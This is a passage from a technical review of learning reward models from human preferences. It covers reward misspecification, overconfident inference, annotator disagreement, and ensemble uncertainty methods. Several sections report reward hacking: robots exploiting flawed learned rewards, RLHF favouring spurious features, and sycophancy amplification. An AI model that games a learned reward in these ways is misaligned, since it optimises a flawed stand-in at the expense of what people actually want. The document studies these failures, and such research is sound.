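In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the unsuccessful behaviour higher than the behaviour of the robot trained on the true reward, so the failures were not due to poor reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, most training movements approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In Reacher, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the arm learned to spin.

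In these experiments the network's inputs contained everything it needed, so the relevant features were underspecified rather than missing. Tien and colleagues then removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had the full information. The task was still possible with the restricted inputs, because a robot that had them succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. The learned reward had put more weight on one joint angle and two parts of the robot's action, none of which affected the true reward, and on one part of the spoon's distance from the mouth.

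The error caused by the missing food information was measurable even before reinforcement learning took the robot into unfamiliar situations. Tien and colleagues compared the learned and true rewards using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent. On movements like those in the training data, the distance was 0.684 without the food information and 0.165 with it. But calculating this distance requires the true reward, which nobody has outside a simulation.

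A larger network made the problem harder to see. On movements like the training data, a network with three layers of 256 units was slightly closer to the true reward than the usual smaller network (0.210 against 0.233). On the movements that reinforcement learning produced, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598). This is direct evidence that a more flexible model can look better on familiar data and be worse on the movements that reinforcement learning produces, though the comparison covers only two network sizes. Larger networks did not always lead to worse behaviour, and in the feeding task with the largest dataset they steadily improved it.

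The itch-scratching task shows that training can miss the right reward even when the hypothesis space is rich enough. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that scratched. The inputs already contained the positions and forces a network needed to work out whether a scratch had happened, but performance improved drastically when the researchers added a single input that recorded this directly. Training is not guaranteed to find the best hypothesis in a large space, even though, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, that hypothesis can be very close to the ideal predictor.

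The networks in this study were tiny by current standards, and a formula supplied the preferences. Recent papers describe the same weakness in language reward models. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the standard design produces one overconfident score with no measure of uncertainty, and its dense internal features make it prone to spurious correlations. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture:

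r = α·q + (1−α)·s

Here q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, an answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 scores 0.55, and a worse answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.8 scores 0.70. Training towards high scores favours the worse answer. The paper includes a case where RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward seemed predictive during training.

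### More data, more certainty

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every hypothesis, but it can still become confident when its hypotheses fit the data badly. This happened after only three pushes in the mug example, and the effect becomes stronger with more data.

Suppose people choose A over B in 60% of comparisons of a certain kind. A learner has two hypotheses, one predicting 90% and the other 20%, so both are wrong. If the two start out equally probable, each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), and each choice of B divides them by 8 (0.8/0.1). After ten comparisons, six of them A, the first hypothesis is about twice as probable as the second. After 100 comparisons, 60 of them A, it is more than 1,100 times as probable. The learner is now 99.9% certain of a hypothesis that predicts people will choose B 10% of the time, although they have chosen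 it 40% of the time.

In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk described how, as data accumulate, probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, meaning those that give the data the highest log probability on average. The learner ends up at the truth if the hypothesis space contains it, and at the nearest wrong hypothesis otherwise. A narrow distribution therefore shows that one hypothesis fits the data better than the alternatives, but that hypothesis may still fit poorly.

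Even the best-fitting reward model can get the direction of a preference wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups, where no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the choices between answers. The average log-odds of these choices favour the first group, but the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits unlimited data gives that group a lower average score than the second.

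A more flexible network can usually fit the data more closely even when none of its possible reward functions is correct, so the misfit in each comparison is smaller and takes more comparisons to detect. The posterior probability may also stay spread across several reward functions, because networks with very different weights can make the same predictions for all the training comparisons. Those networks may still score unfamiliar answers differently, which is the main reason for training an ensemble.

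### Accuracy on new comparisons

Testing the model on comparisons it did not train on catches memorisation. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, networks trained on random labels did no better than chance on new photographs. When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but their errors on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

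Accuracy below 100% could mean that the model is missing something or that people answer inconsistently. To tell which, researchers need a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that any model could reach given how inconsistent the answers are. If accuracy on new comparisons stays well below the ceiling, the model has failed to learn something predictable.

The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is hard to estimate from the agreement between annotators, which Casper and colleagues put as low as 63% in some studies. Suppose two people agree on 63% of comparisons. If all the comparisons are equally hard, each person gives the more popular answer about 75.5% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63), so the ceiling is about 75.5%. If instead 26% of the comparisons have an obvious answer and the rest are coin flips, the two people still agree 63% of the time (0.26 + 0.74/2), but the ceiling is only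 63%. A reward model with 63% accuracy would be more than 12 points below the ceiling in the first case and already at it in the second. Asking many people about the same pairs would show which case applies, but it would cost more.

A model can also reach the ceiling while missing something important. If annotators disagree because they want different things, their disagreement lowers the ceiling, and a model that ignores what each of them wants can still reach it.

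Accuracy on new comparisons also can't reveal a stand-in that works equally well in the training and test data. The preferences in the main experiments of Tien and colleagues had no noise, so the highest possible accuracy was 100%. The models in the table fell 2 to 7 points short. That gap might have been a warning, but some models with more than 99% accuracy also led to poor behaviour. With simulated noise in the preferences, models that scored 99.5% on validation data sometimes led to worse behaviour than models that trained on less data and scored 98.5%.

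### Comparing whole hypothesis spaces

Another response is to judge the hypothesis space by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over all the hypotheses in the space, weighted by their prior probabilities. A flexible space has to spread its probability over many possible datasets, which leaves less for any particular one.

Suppose a person answers without noise and each space assigns equal prior probability to every pattern of answers it can fit. With three features, Cover's count gives 134 such patterns, so each has a probability of 1/134. With 12 features, all 4,096 patterns fit, so each has a probability of 1/4,096. If the person's answers form one of the 134 patterns, they support the three-feature space about 31 times more strongly. If they don't, that space assigns them zero probability, so its three features cannot be the whole explanation.

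In this example, the 12-feature space gives every pattern the same probability as coin flips would, so a perfect fit is no evidence for that space over random answers. The best-fitting β, however, would be infinite. The marginal likelihood corrects this false confidence, which comes from fitting too easily.

Comparing hypothesis spaces does not reveal what is missing from all of them. If the true reason for the answers lies outside both spaces, the comparison only shows which one predicts the answers better, and a space with a good stand-in for the missing feature can score higher. For a neural network, the comparison also requires averaging over all possible settings of a huge number of weights, which is difficult in practice. The result depends on the prior over those weights, which few people would claim to know. This is one reason to share Hüllermeier and Waegeman's doubts about comparing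 whole hypothesis spaces.

### Simulating the person's answers

An engineer can run a posterior predictive check without a rival hypothesis space. The engineer draws rewards from the learner's current probabilities, simulates the feedback people would give if those rewards were right, and compares it with the real feedback. In the example with 100 comparisons, the favoured hypothesis predicts about 90 choices of A, with a standard deviation of 3. The real number is 60, which is ten standard deviations lower. The hypothesis clearly fails the check, even though the learner is 99.9% certain of it.

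But a flexible model would learn the 60% rate and pass, so the engineer needs a more specific check. Suppose people prefer answers whose cited sources exist, and the reward model cannot tell real sources from invented ones. For 100 new pairs in which one answer cites a real source and the other an invented one, the model predicts that people will choose the answer with the real source 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. People choose it 90 times. A check that sorts the answers by whether their sources exist finds this discrepancy of eight standard deviations, while one that sorts them by length might find nothing.

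Such a check can therefore reveal a missing feature that the engineer already suspects and can measure another way. It also has to use new comparisons, because a network that has memorised its training answers will reproduce them in any simulation, however the engineer sorts them.

### More varied feedback

Bobu and colleagues propose more, and more diverse, feedback as the remedy. They argue that each input might fit some hypothesis, but eventually no single hypothesis will fit them all. Cover's formula supports this argument when the set of features is fixed. With 12 features, any pattern of answers to 12 comparisons can be fitted by some set of weights. With 24 comparisons, this is true of half the possible patterns, and with 48, of only about 1 in 5,800, so a misfit would almost certainly show.

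The argument is weaker for a network with more parameters than there are comparisons, because it can keep fitting the comparisons as their number grows. Adding comparisons also does little if they resemble the old ones. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3%, still far below the 99% achieved with the true reward. In the itch-scratching task, the same increase raised it from 0% to 1.3%.

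Tien and colleagues had more success with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. With 780 pairs, the learned reward scored the poor behaviour it had produced higher than the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward. With 52,326 pairs, it ranked the two correctly. They attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

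What the comparisons contain matters as much as their number. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a language reward model about format or when to refuse, but not about subtle truthfulness. To expose a stand-in, someone has to include cases where it differs from what people care about, such as a movement that carries the spoon past the mouth.

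One way to find such cases is to let the learner produce them. Tien and colleagues took ten movements from the robot's latest behaviour, labelled comparisons of them with each other and with older movements, and retrained both the reward and the robot. They repeated this 50 times. Errors on the test comparisons stayed very low, but the robot still behaved poorly. When they instead penalised the robot for leaving the range of its training movements, its behaviour got worse.

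Even when varied feedback works, it may not produce a warning. If the network's inputs contain the relevant information, as they did for the spoon's position, well-chosen comparisons can correct the reward without a misfit appearing. If the information is absent, as it was for the food, the network can still memorise the new answers or predict them with probabilities closer to 50%, as it would for a person with no preference.

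## Can a language reward model estimate how well it explains each preference?

The robot arm estimated a new β for every push and learned less when β was low. The standard loss for a language reward model instead fixes β at 1, and the comparisons that the model explains worst change it most. Each comparison changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This factor is 0.02 if the model scores the chosen answer 4 points higher than the rejected one, and 0.98 if it scores the chosen answer 4 points lower.

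A single choice between two answers doesn't provide enough information to estimate a separate β for each comparison. The best-fitting β would be infinite if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and zero otherwise, so it would show only whether the person agreed with the model. Researchers therefore need additional information, such as a penalty on extreme values, the language model's own uncertainty, or other comparisons.

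### A scaling factor for each comparison

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a penalty. They give each comparison a scaling factor, τ, and replace the usual loss with

loss = −τ·log σ(gap/τ) + ρ·τ

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Inside the logistic function, 1/τ takes the place of β. The constant ρ sets the penalty, and fixed limits keep τ from becoming too small or too large.

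The aim is a reward model that scores two options far apart when the preference between them is clear and close together when it is unclear. Suppose the limits on τ are 0.1 and 5, ρ is −0.365, and the researchers know how often people choose A over B. If people choose A 90% of the time, the best τ is 5 and the best gap between the scores is 11 points, compared with 2.2 under the standard loss. If they choose A 55% of the time, the best τ is 0.1 and the best gap is 0.02, compared with 0.2 under the standard loss.

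In practice each comparison usually has one label, so the software picks the τ that minimises the loss at the current gap. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this happens where the entropy of σ(gap/τ), a measure of how uncertain that prediction is, equals −ρ. With ρ at −0.365, predictions of 88% and 12% both satisfy this condition, because they are equally uncertain. τ is therefore half the size of the gap, unless that value falls outside τ's limits. If two scores differ by 4 points, τ is 2 whether the person chose the higher-scoring answer or the lower-scoring one. So τ measures how far apart the model puts the two answers, not how well it explains the choice.

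The factor can still improve training. Hong and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, with labels that came directly from a known reward. The total true reward earned, called the return, rose from 2,724 to 2,875 for one robot, from 2,918 to 3,177 for another and from 1,325 to 1,692 for the third. τ also increased with the true difference in reward and, in a text summarisation task, with annotators' ratings of their own confidence. These correlations show that large gaps tend to mark clear preferences when the reward model is roughly right, but an engineer needs another method to find out whether it is right.

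### A dispersion for each prompt

People are more likely to agree on the answer to 1 + 1 than on the best American city to live in. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, build this into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. They give each prompt x a dispersion, φ(x), between 0 and 1. In one version of the method, the choice formula becomes

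P(A over B) = σ(−2·log φ(x)·gap)

so −2·log φ(x) acts as a β for the prompt. If φ is 0.9, this β is about 0.2, and a gap of 1 point means that 55% of people choose A. If φ is 0.1, β is about 4.6 and the same gap means 99%.

Chen and colleagues estimate φ without learning from human labels. They run the chosen and the rejected answer through the language model and compute the entropy of its predictions for each next token (a word or part of a word). They treat high entropy as high dispersion. They then scale the estimates so that the average β in the dataset is 1, the value at which the method reduces to DPO. Because the calculation averages over both answers, swapping every label would leave the estimates unchanged. A factual question with a standard answer would get a low dispersion even if the annotators had chosen between the answers at random.

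The gains in performance were mostly small. GPT-4 favoured the answers of a small model trained with this version over those of one trained with DPO on the same data 57.7% of the time in one setting and 50.7% in another. With a larger model, Llama-3-8B, a standard win rate rose from 42.6% to 43.1%, with standard deviations of about 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues tested their estimate of φ against true values only on simulated rankings. They also leave open why the method outperforms DPO and how the dispersion contributes.

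### Preference strength and wrong labels

An earlier project used the other comparisons in the dataset. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic of human choices between chatbot answers. All ten used the same comparisons in different random orders. For each comparison, the researchers averaged the ten gaps between the chosen and rejected answers' scores and called the result the *preference strength*.

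For about 25% of the training comparisons, the strength was below zero, meaning that on average the models scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on these labels. These disagreements with the labels were visible because the reward models had not fitted every label, unlike the image classifiers that reproduced random labels.

For example, a request for a singer's home address, where the chosen answer refused and the rejected one complied, had a strength of 9.16. A request for help with a running routine had a strength of 0.0027, because both answers asked nearly the same question about what kind of running or programme the person wanted.

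To check the scores, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels on the 500 comparisons with the highest strength, 54.4% on those with strength near zero, and 16.4% on the 500 with the lowest. They also split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation data, those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and most of the rest did much better.

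The researchers then flipped the labels of the lowest 20%, and models trained on the flipped labels did better. They also tried *label smoothing*, which treats a label as slightly uncertain. If a label counts as 90% certain, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 points, so training doesn't push the scores further apart than that. Finally, they added a margin that requires a larger gap for preferences with higher strength. Reward models trained on corrected or smoothed labels made reinforcement learning more stable, even without the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. According to GPT-4's judgements, the resulting chatbots improved clearly on harmful requests but less on ordinary ones.

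This is good evidence that preference strength can identify labels that conflict with the general pattern in the data. Flipping such a label is right only if the person should have followed that pattern. GPT-4 can't determine whether they should have, because it is given the same text as the reward models and has no more information about that person.

### A β for each annotator

If the dataset records who gave each label, an engineer can estimate a β for each person and use a shared reward model for the scores. Suppose every annotator compares 20 pairs in which the scores differ by 1 point. Someone who chooses the higher-scoring answer 18 times gets a β of about 2.2, while someone who chooses it 10 times gets a β of zero. The second person might have been clicking at random, or consistently applying a criterion that the scores don't reflect, such as whether the cited sources exist.

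Another annotator might choose the higher-scoring answer only twice. A careless person wouldn't avoid the higher-scoring answers so reliably, so this annotator probably wants something different from the majority. The best-fitting β is −2.2, but if the method only allows positive values, the estimate falls to zero as well. A developer who interprets β as rationality and gives less weight to people with a low β would then ignore a consistent minority along with people who click at random.

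Learning separate feature weights for each person would avoid this, but it takes more data. Even a single β is imprecise with 20 answers. For the person with a β of zero, the 95% range is about −0.9 to 0.9.

### Four causes of a poor fit

Careless labels, disagreement between people, other hidden context and missing features can all make a preference look improbable. Asking again would help to separate them:

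| Cause | Same person, same comparison | Other people, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Careless label | The answer often changes | Most people choose the other answer |
| Disagreement | The answer stays the same | The split persists |
| Other hidden context, such as the labelling instructions | The answer changes if the context does | People in the same context agree |
| Missing feature | The answer stays the same | People agree with each other but not with the model |

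Most datasets don't contain enough repeated labels for this. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) try to detect the problem from ordinary comparisons. They define hidden context broadly, to include the annotator's identity, objective and random errors of judgement.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students about college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users slightly dislike the information and lose 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Including it then benefits users by 3.2 units on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But the comparisons show only that 80% of people chose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher. The model predicts the choices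 perfectly, so there is no misfit to find.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and hidden context of any kind, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats another answer. The ranking does not depend directly on how much people care.

Their alternative replaces the single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

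P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The comparisons can reveal s because an answer that divides people produces more upsets. With a standard deviation of 1 for both answers, an answer with a mean 2 points lower wins about 8% of the time. If its own standard deviation is 3, it wins about 26% of the time. The spread does not represent a shortage of data, and it can remain even with unlimited comparisons.

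To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' mean scores. They attribute the rest, the spread of scores within each answer, to hidden context. They tested r² on HH-RLHF, in which half of the labels record which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves has no input showing which criterion the annotator used. The table gives r² for the version above and for a categorical version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

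| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² drops when the two kinds of labels are combined, so the measure responds to hidden context. But r² is 0.53 for the combined labels in one version and for the harmlessness labels alone in the other. An engineer with only the combined dataset would have one r² value and nothing to compare it with. The robot's β had the same weakness, and Bobu and colleagues needed pushes with known labels to calibrate it.

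The distributions were more useful as a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The standard model trained on both halves did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The categorical version did so for 32.1% when they used its average score, but only 13.4% when they used a pessimistic score from the bottom 1% of the distribution. The categorical version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

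These results also bear on the flipped labels, because Wang and colleagues used the same dataset. An annotator told to pick the more helpful answer might correctly choose one that complies with a dangerous request. Reward models trained on both halves could give that choice a negative strength, and flipping the label would then replace a correct judgment of helpfulness with a judgment of harmlessness. It is unknown how many of the 25% are of this kind, but Wang and colleagues suggest that a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may explain the smaller gains on ordinary requests.

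### How often people really disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several labels for each comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers left out comparisons on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

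The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, several of which could apply to the same comparison. The amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In about a fifth of each, the prompt had more than one valid interpretation. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Sorting the causes takes judgement, and the three authors who labelled the same examples agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even so, a developer who treats every minority label as noise is probably wrong about most of them.

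They next tested whether a reward model can identify the comparisons that divide people. When a model gives each answer a single score, the natural warning sign is a small gap between the two scores. They measured how well this sign works by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divisive comparison has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen one on which people agree. Guessing gives 0.5. The single-score models, including two large public ones, reached between 0.40 and 0.49. At 0.40, the divisive comparison had the larger gap about 60% of the time. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's hardly changed these results.

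Models that output a distribution did better, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.65. The model trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss had the lowest AUROC, 0.55, and predicted only 53% of preferences on MultiPref correctly, compared with about 66% for a standard model. Zhang and colleagues improved on this loss by using all the labels for each comparison, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. Even an AUROC of 0.65 is weak, because it means that about a third of the time the model rates a divisive comparison as less likely to be divisive than one annotators agreed on.

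Even a weak detector can help a person decide which prompts to review. Zhang and colleagues applied their best model to the prompts of WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. Twenty-one raised the question of whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, and another eight were ambiguous. These ratings can help an engineer find disagreement, but the model had learned from repeated labels how annotators' ratings vary. A feature that the model lacks but all annotators care about would not produce such variation.

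### A misfit that shows and one that doesn't

Suppose people compare three answers to the same prompt and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. A scalar reward, meaning one score per answer, can't reproduce this cycle. The three score differences around the cycle must add up to zero, and since the three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all the answers the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every comparison, with an average loss of 0.693. Predicting the true percentages would give a loss of 0.611. A larger network can't close this gap if it still gives each answer a single score.

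An engineer can look for such a gap by training a second network that reads both answers together and predicts the choice without scoring each answer separately. In this example, the second network could reach a log loss of 0.611. Over 100 new comparisons, it would typically assign the observed choices about 3,700 times the probability that the scalar model does. But the data must include at least three answers to the same prompt, and each entry in MultiPref, for example, has only two.

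Disagreement between people couldn't produce this cycle alone if the same population judged all three pairs. Someone with a consistent ranking of the three answers agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so if everyone ranked consistently, the three percentages would average at most 67%. They average 70%, so some people must be judging an answer differently depending on which answer it is compared with.

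Now suppose 70% of annotators always prefer A to B and the other 30% always prefer B. With a score gap of 0.85, the model predicts a 70% chance that A is chosen, and its loss is 0.611, the lowest any model can reach without data on which annotator is choosing. The model fits the pooled data exactly, so a larger network, a second network that reads both answers, or an estimate of β would not reveal a problem.

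The data would look the same if every annotator chose A with a probability of 70%. Asking the same person twice would separate the two cases, because people with fixed preferences repeat their answer every time, while people who choose at random with these odds repeat it only 58% of the time. Asking different people wouldn't help, because two randomly chosen annotators agree 58% of the time in both cases. If the model received the annotator's identity as an input, its loss could fall almost to zero with fixed preferences but would stay at 0.611 with random choices.

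So a poor fit and a serious omission can occur separately. The cycle causes a poor fit even if equal scores treat nobody badly, whereas the perfect fit gives no sign that the favoured answer is wrong for 30% of people every time.

### Is the reward wrong, or the model of choice?

Even a clear misfit may come from a wrong formula for how people choose, rather than from something the reward model lacks, because every prediction depends on both. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 6, 3 and 0, and the reward model can represent them. People follow the Bradley–Terry formula, except that in 10% of comparisons they aren't paying attention and pick at random. They then choose A over B about 91% of the time, and B over C just as often. Under the Bradley–Terry formula alone, each of these rates implies a gap of about 2.3 points, so A should lead C by about 4.6 points and win 99% of the time, but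 it wins only 95%.

No set of three scores fits all these percentages under the standard formula. Adding the 10% of random picks to the formula removes the misfit completely, without changing what the reward can represent. An engineer who responded to the misfit by looking for a missing feature would not find its cause.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's β also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of choice. But for the robot arm, an efficient push was at least a reasonable standard for what a competent person would do. The standard is much less clear when people compare texts. If annotators choose longer answers, they may value the detail, or they may be skimming and taking length as a sign of effort. Both explanations can predict the same choices, but only the first is a reason to train a chatbot to write more.

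Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even for a learner that already knows everything the person would do.

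Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's choices is often wrong. One very simple explanation is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes mistakes. Another reverses both the reward and the planner, and is about as simple as the true explanation. The Boltzmann formula allows this kind of reversal because it depends only on β times the reward. A person with a β of 2 who likes accurate answers makes the same choices as a person with a β of −2 who dislikes them. Requiring β to be positive excludes the second description, but that requirement is an assumption about people that can't be inferred from their choices. The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to write it.

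These results concern a learner that makes no assumptions about how people choose. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, it shows that for any dataset there is a hypothetical person who behaves as closely as desired to the assumed model, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible value. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, and real people are unlikely to deviate in that way.

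Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each choice's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c)·D

where D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.02, the bound is 0.08, and halving D halves it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also report that small divergences did not lead to large reward errors in simple simulated worlds and a lunar-landing game, including with a bias that they derived from real players.

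The bound is reassuring for a robot with a few known features but less useful here. It assumes that the true reward is in the learner's hypothesis space and that the data identify it, so it limits the distortion from a wrong model of choice when no feature is missing. It also requires concavity in the model's parameters, which neural networks generally lack.

To tell the two explanations apart, an engineer needs evidence about how people judge as well as what they chose. For example, annotators could judge the same answers again with more time and a checklist of facts. If they no longer preferred longer answers, skimming would be the likelier explanation, but if they still did, detail probably matters to them. This test assumes that the slower judgement is a better guide to what people want. That is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, which no amount of observed behaviour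 can establish.

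## Do uncertainty estimates and ensemble disagreement reveal what a reward model lacks?

Unlike β, ensemble disagreement can be measured without a human choice. If several reward models score the same answer very differently, the training data probably was not enough to determine how good that answer is.

Ensemble disagreement can reveal a missing feature only if lacking it makes the models score answers differently from one another. Suppose five models all predict that people will choose A over B about 90% of the time, but one person after another chooses B. The models can't explain these choices, but they still agree with each other, so disagreement stays low.

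### Building an ensemble

Training the same network twice on the same comparisons gives two different reward models, because training involves random choices. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, relied only on this randomness. They copied one language model five times, gave each copy a new final layer with random initial values, and trained all five on the same data in different orders. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, also varied the data through a form of bootstrapping. For each model, every comparison had an even chance of counting twice or not at all.

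The members of these ensembles share their *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. To test how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five models from scratch, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and fine-tuned each one five times on the task data. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size, so they could compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

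A design that needs less compute uses one network with several final layers, or heads. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained a reward model with about two billion parameters, added nine heads beside the original one, and froze everything except the heads. Each head computes a score from the same 2,048 internal numbers, so the ten heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and their scores can differ only because the heads weight those numbers differently.

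The scores also need a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set. If two models differed only in that one scored every answer to a prompt 5 points higher, their raw scores would differ even though they predicted the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Banerjee and colleagues checked the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, and found that it still differed substantially across their ten heads.

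### From several scores to one

Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each answer. Coste and colleagues compare three ways to get one from an ensemble: the mean of the members' scores, the minimum, and

R = mean − λ·variance

Here the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance in one of their rules.

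Suppose five reward models score an answer 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4.4. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean gives −0.2 when λ is 0.5, a value that worked well for Coste and colleagues. Taking the minimum gives 0. If the 6 is a mistake, both rules keep the language model from being rewarded for it. With the plain mean, one faulty model could still make a bad answer look good.

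Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

R = −c·log( average of exp(−r/c) )

The average is over the members' scores, r. The formula can be derived by assuming an adversary who shifts probability towards the lowest scores but incurs a penalty for moving away from the ensemble's own distribution. The constant c sets the size of this penalty. If c is very large, the adversary can't shift the probability and the formula gives the mean. As c approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2c, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2c).

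The third rule can go wrong when the scores don't follow a bell curve. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 3 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance 2.56. At c = 2, the full formula gives 1.35 and the bell-curve version 1.56. At c = 0.25, the full formula gives −0.6, but the bell-curve version gives −2.92, lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the bell-curve version as a default, because a small ensemble can't estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% of its value.

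The paper is purely theoretical. In its second derivation, which has no adversary, uncertainty raises an answer's score. Lowering the score is therefore a choice to be cautious and doesn't follow from the uncertainty alone.

### Uncertainty from a single model

Training several large models is expensive, so some researchers estimate uncertainty from one. Hahami and colleagues describe two approaches.

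A *Bayesian last layer* keeps the network's internal numbers fixed and treats only the final weights as uncertain. If h is the list of internal numbers for an answer and S is the covariance matrix of the weights, then

variance of the score = hᵀSh

For example, suppose a reward model has just two internal numbers, one for detail and one for politeness. The training comparisons contain a lot of information about the weight on detail and none about the weight on politeness, so the variances of the two weights are 0.01 and 1. The reward's standard deviation is 0.1 for a detailed answer with h = (1, 0) and about 1 for a detailed and polite one with h = (1, 1), so the method correctly flags politeness as an underspecified feature.

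Now suppose people also care whether an answer's cited sources exist, but neither internal number depends on this. Two answers that differ only in whether their sources are real have the same h, so they get the same score and the same variance. The method assumes that the network computes the right features and that only their weights are uncertain. This assumption is false when a feature is missing.

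The other approach trains the network to output a distribution of scores for each answer. One version learns the quantiles of this distribution, and the language model then trains on the lower ones. As with the models of Siththaranjan and colleagues, a wide distribution may only mean that people disagree. A narrow one predicts consistent judgements, but this prediction can be wrong. If the training data contain no answers with invented sources, nothing in training widens the distribution for an answer that has them.

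### Does disagreement predict error?

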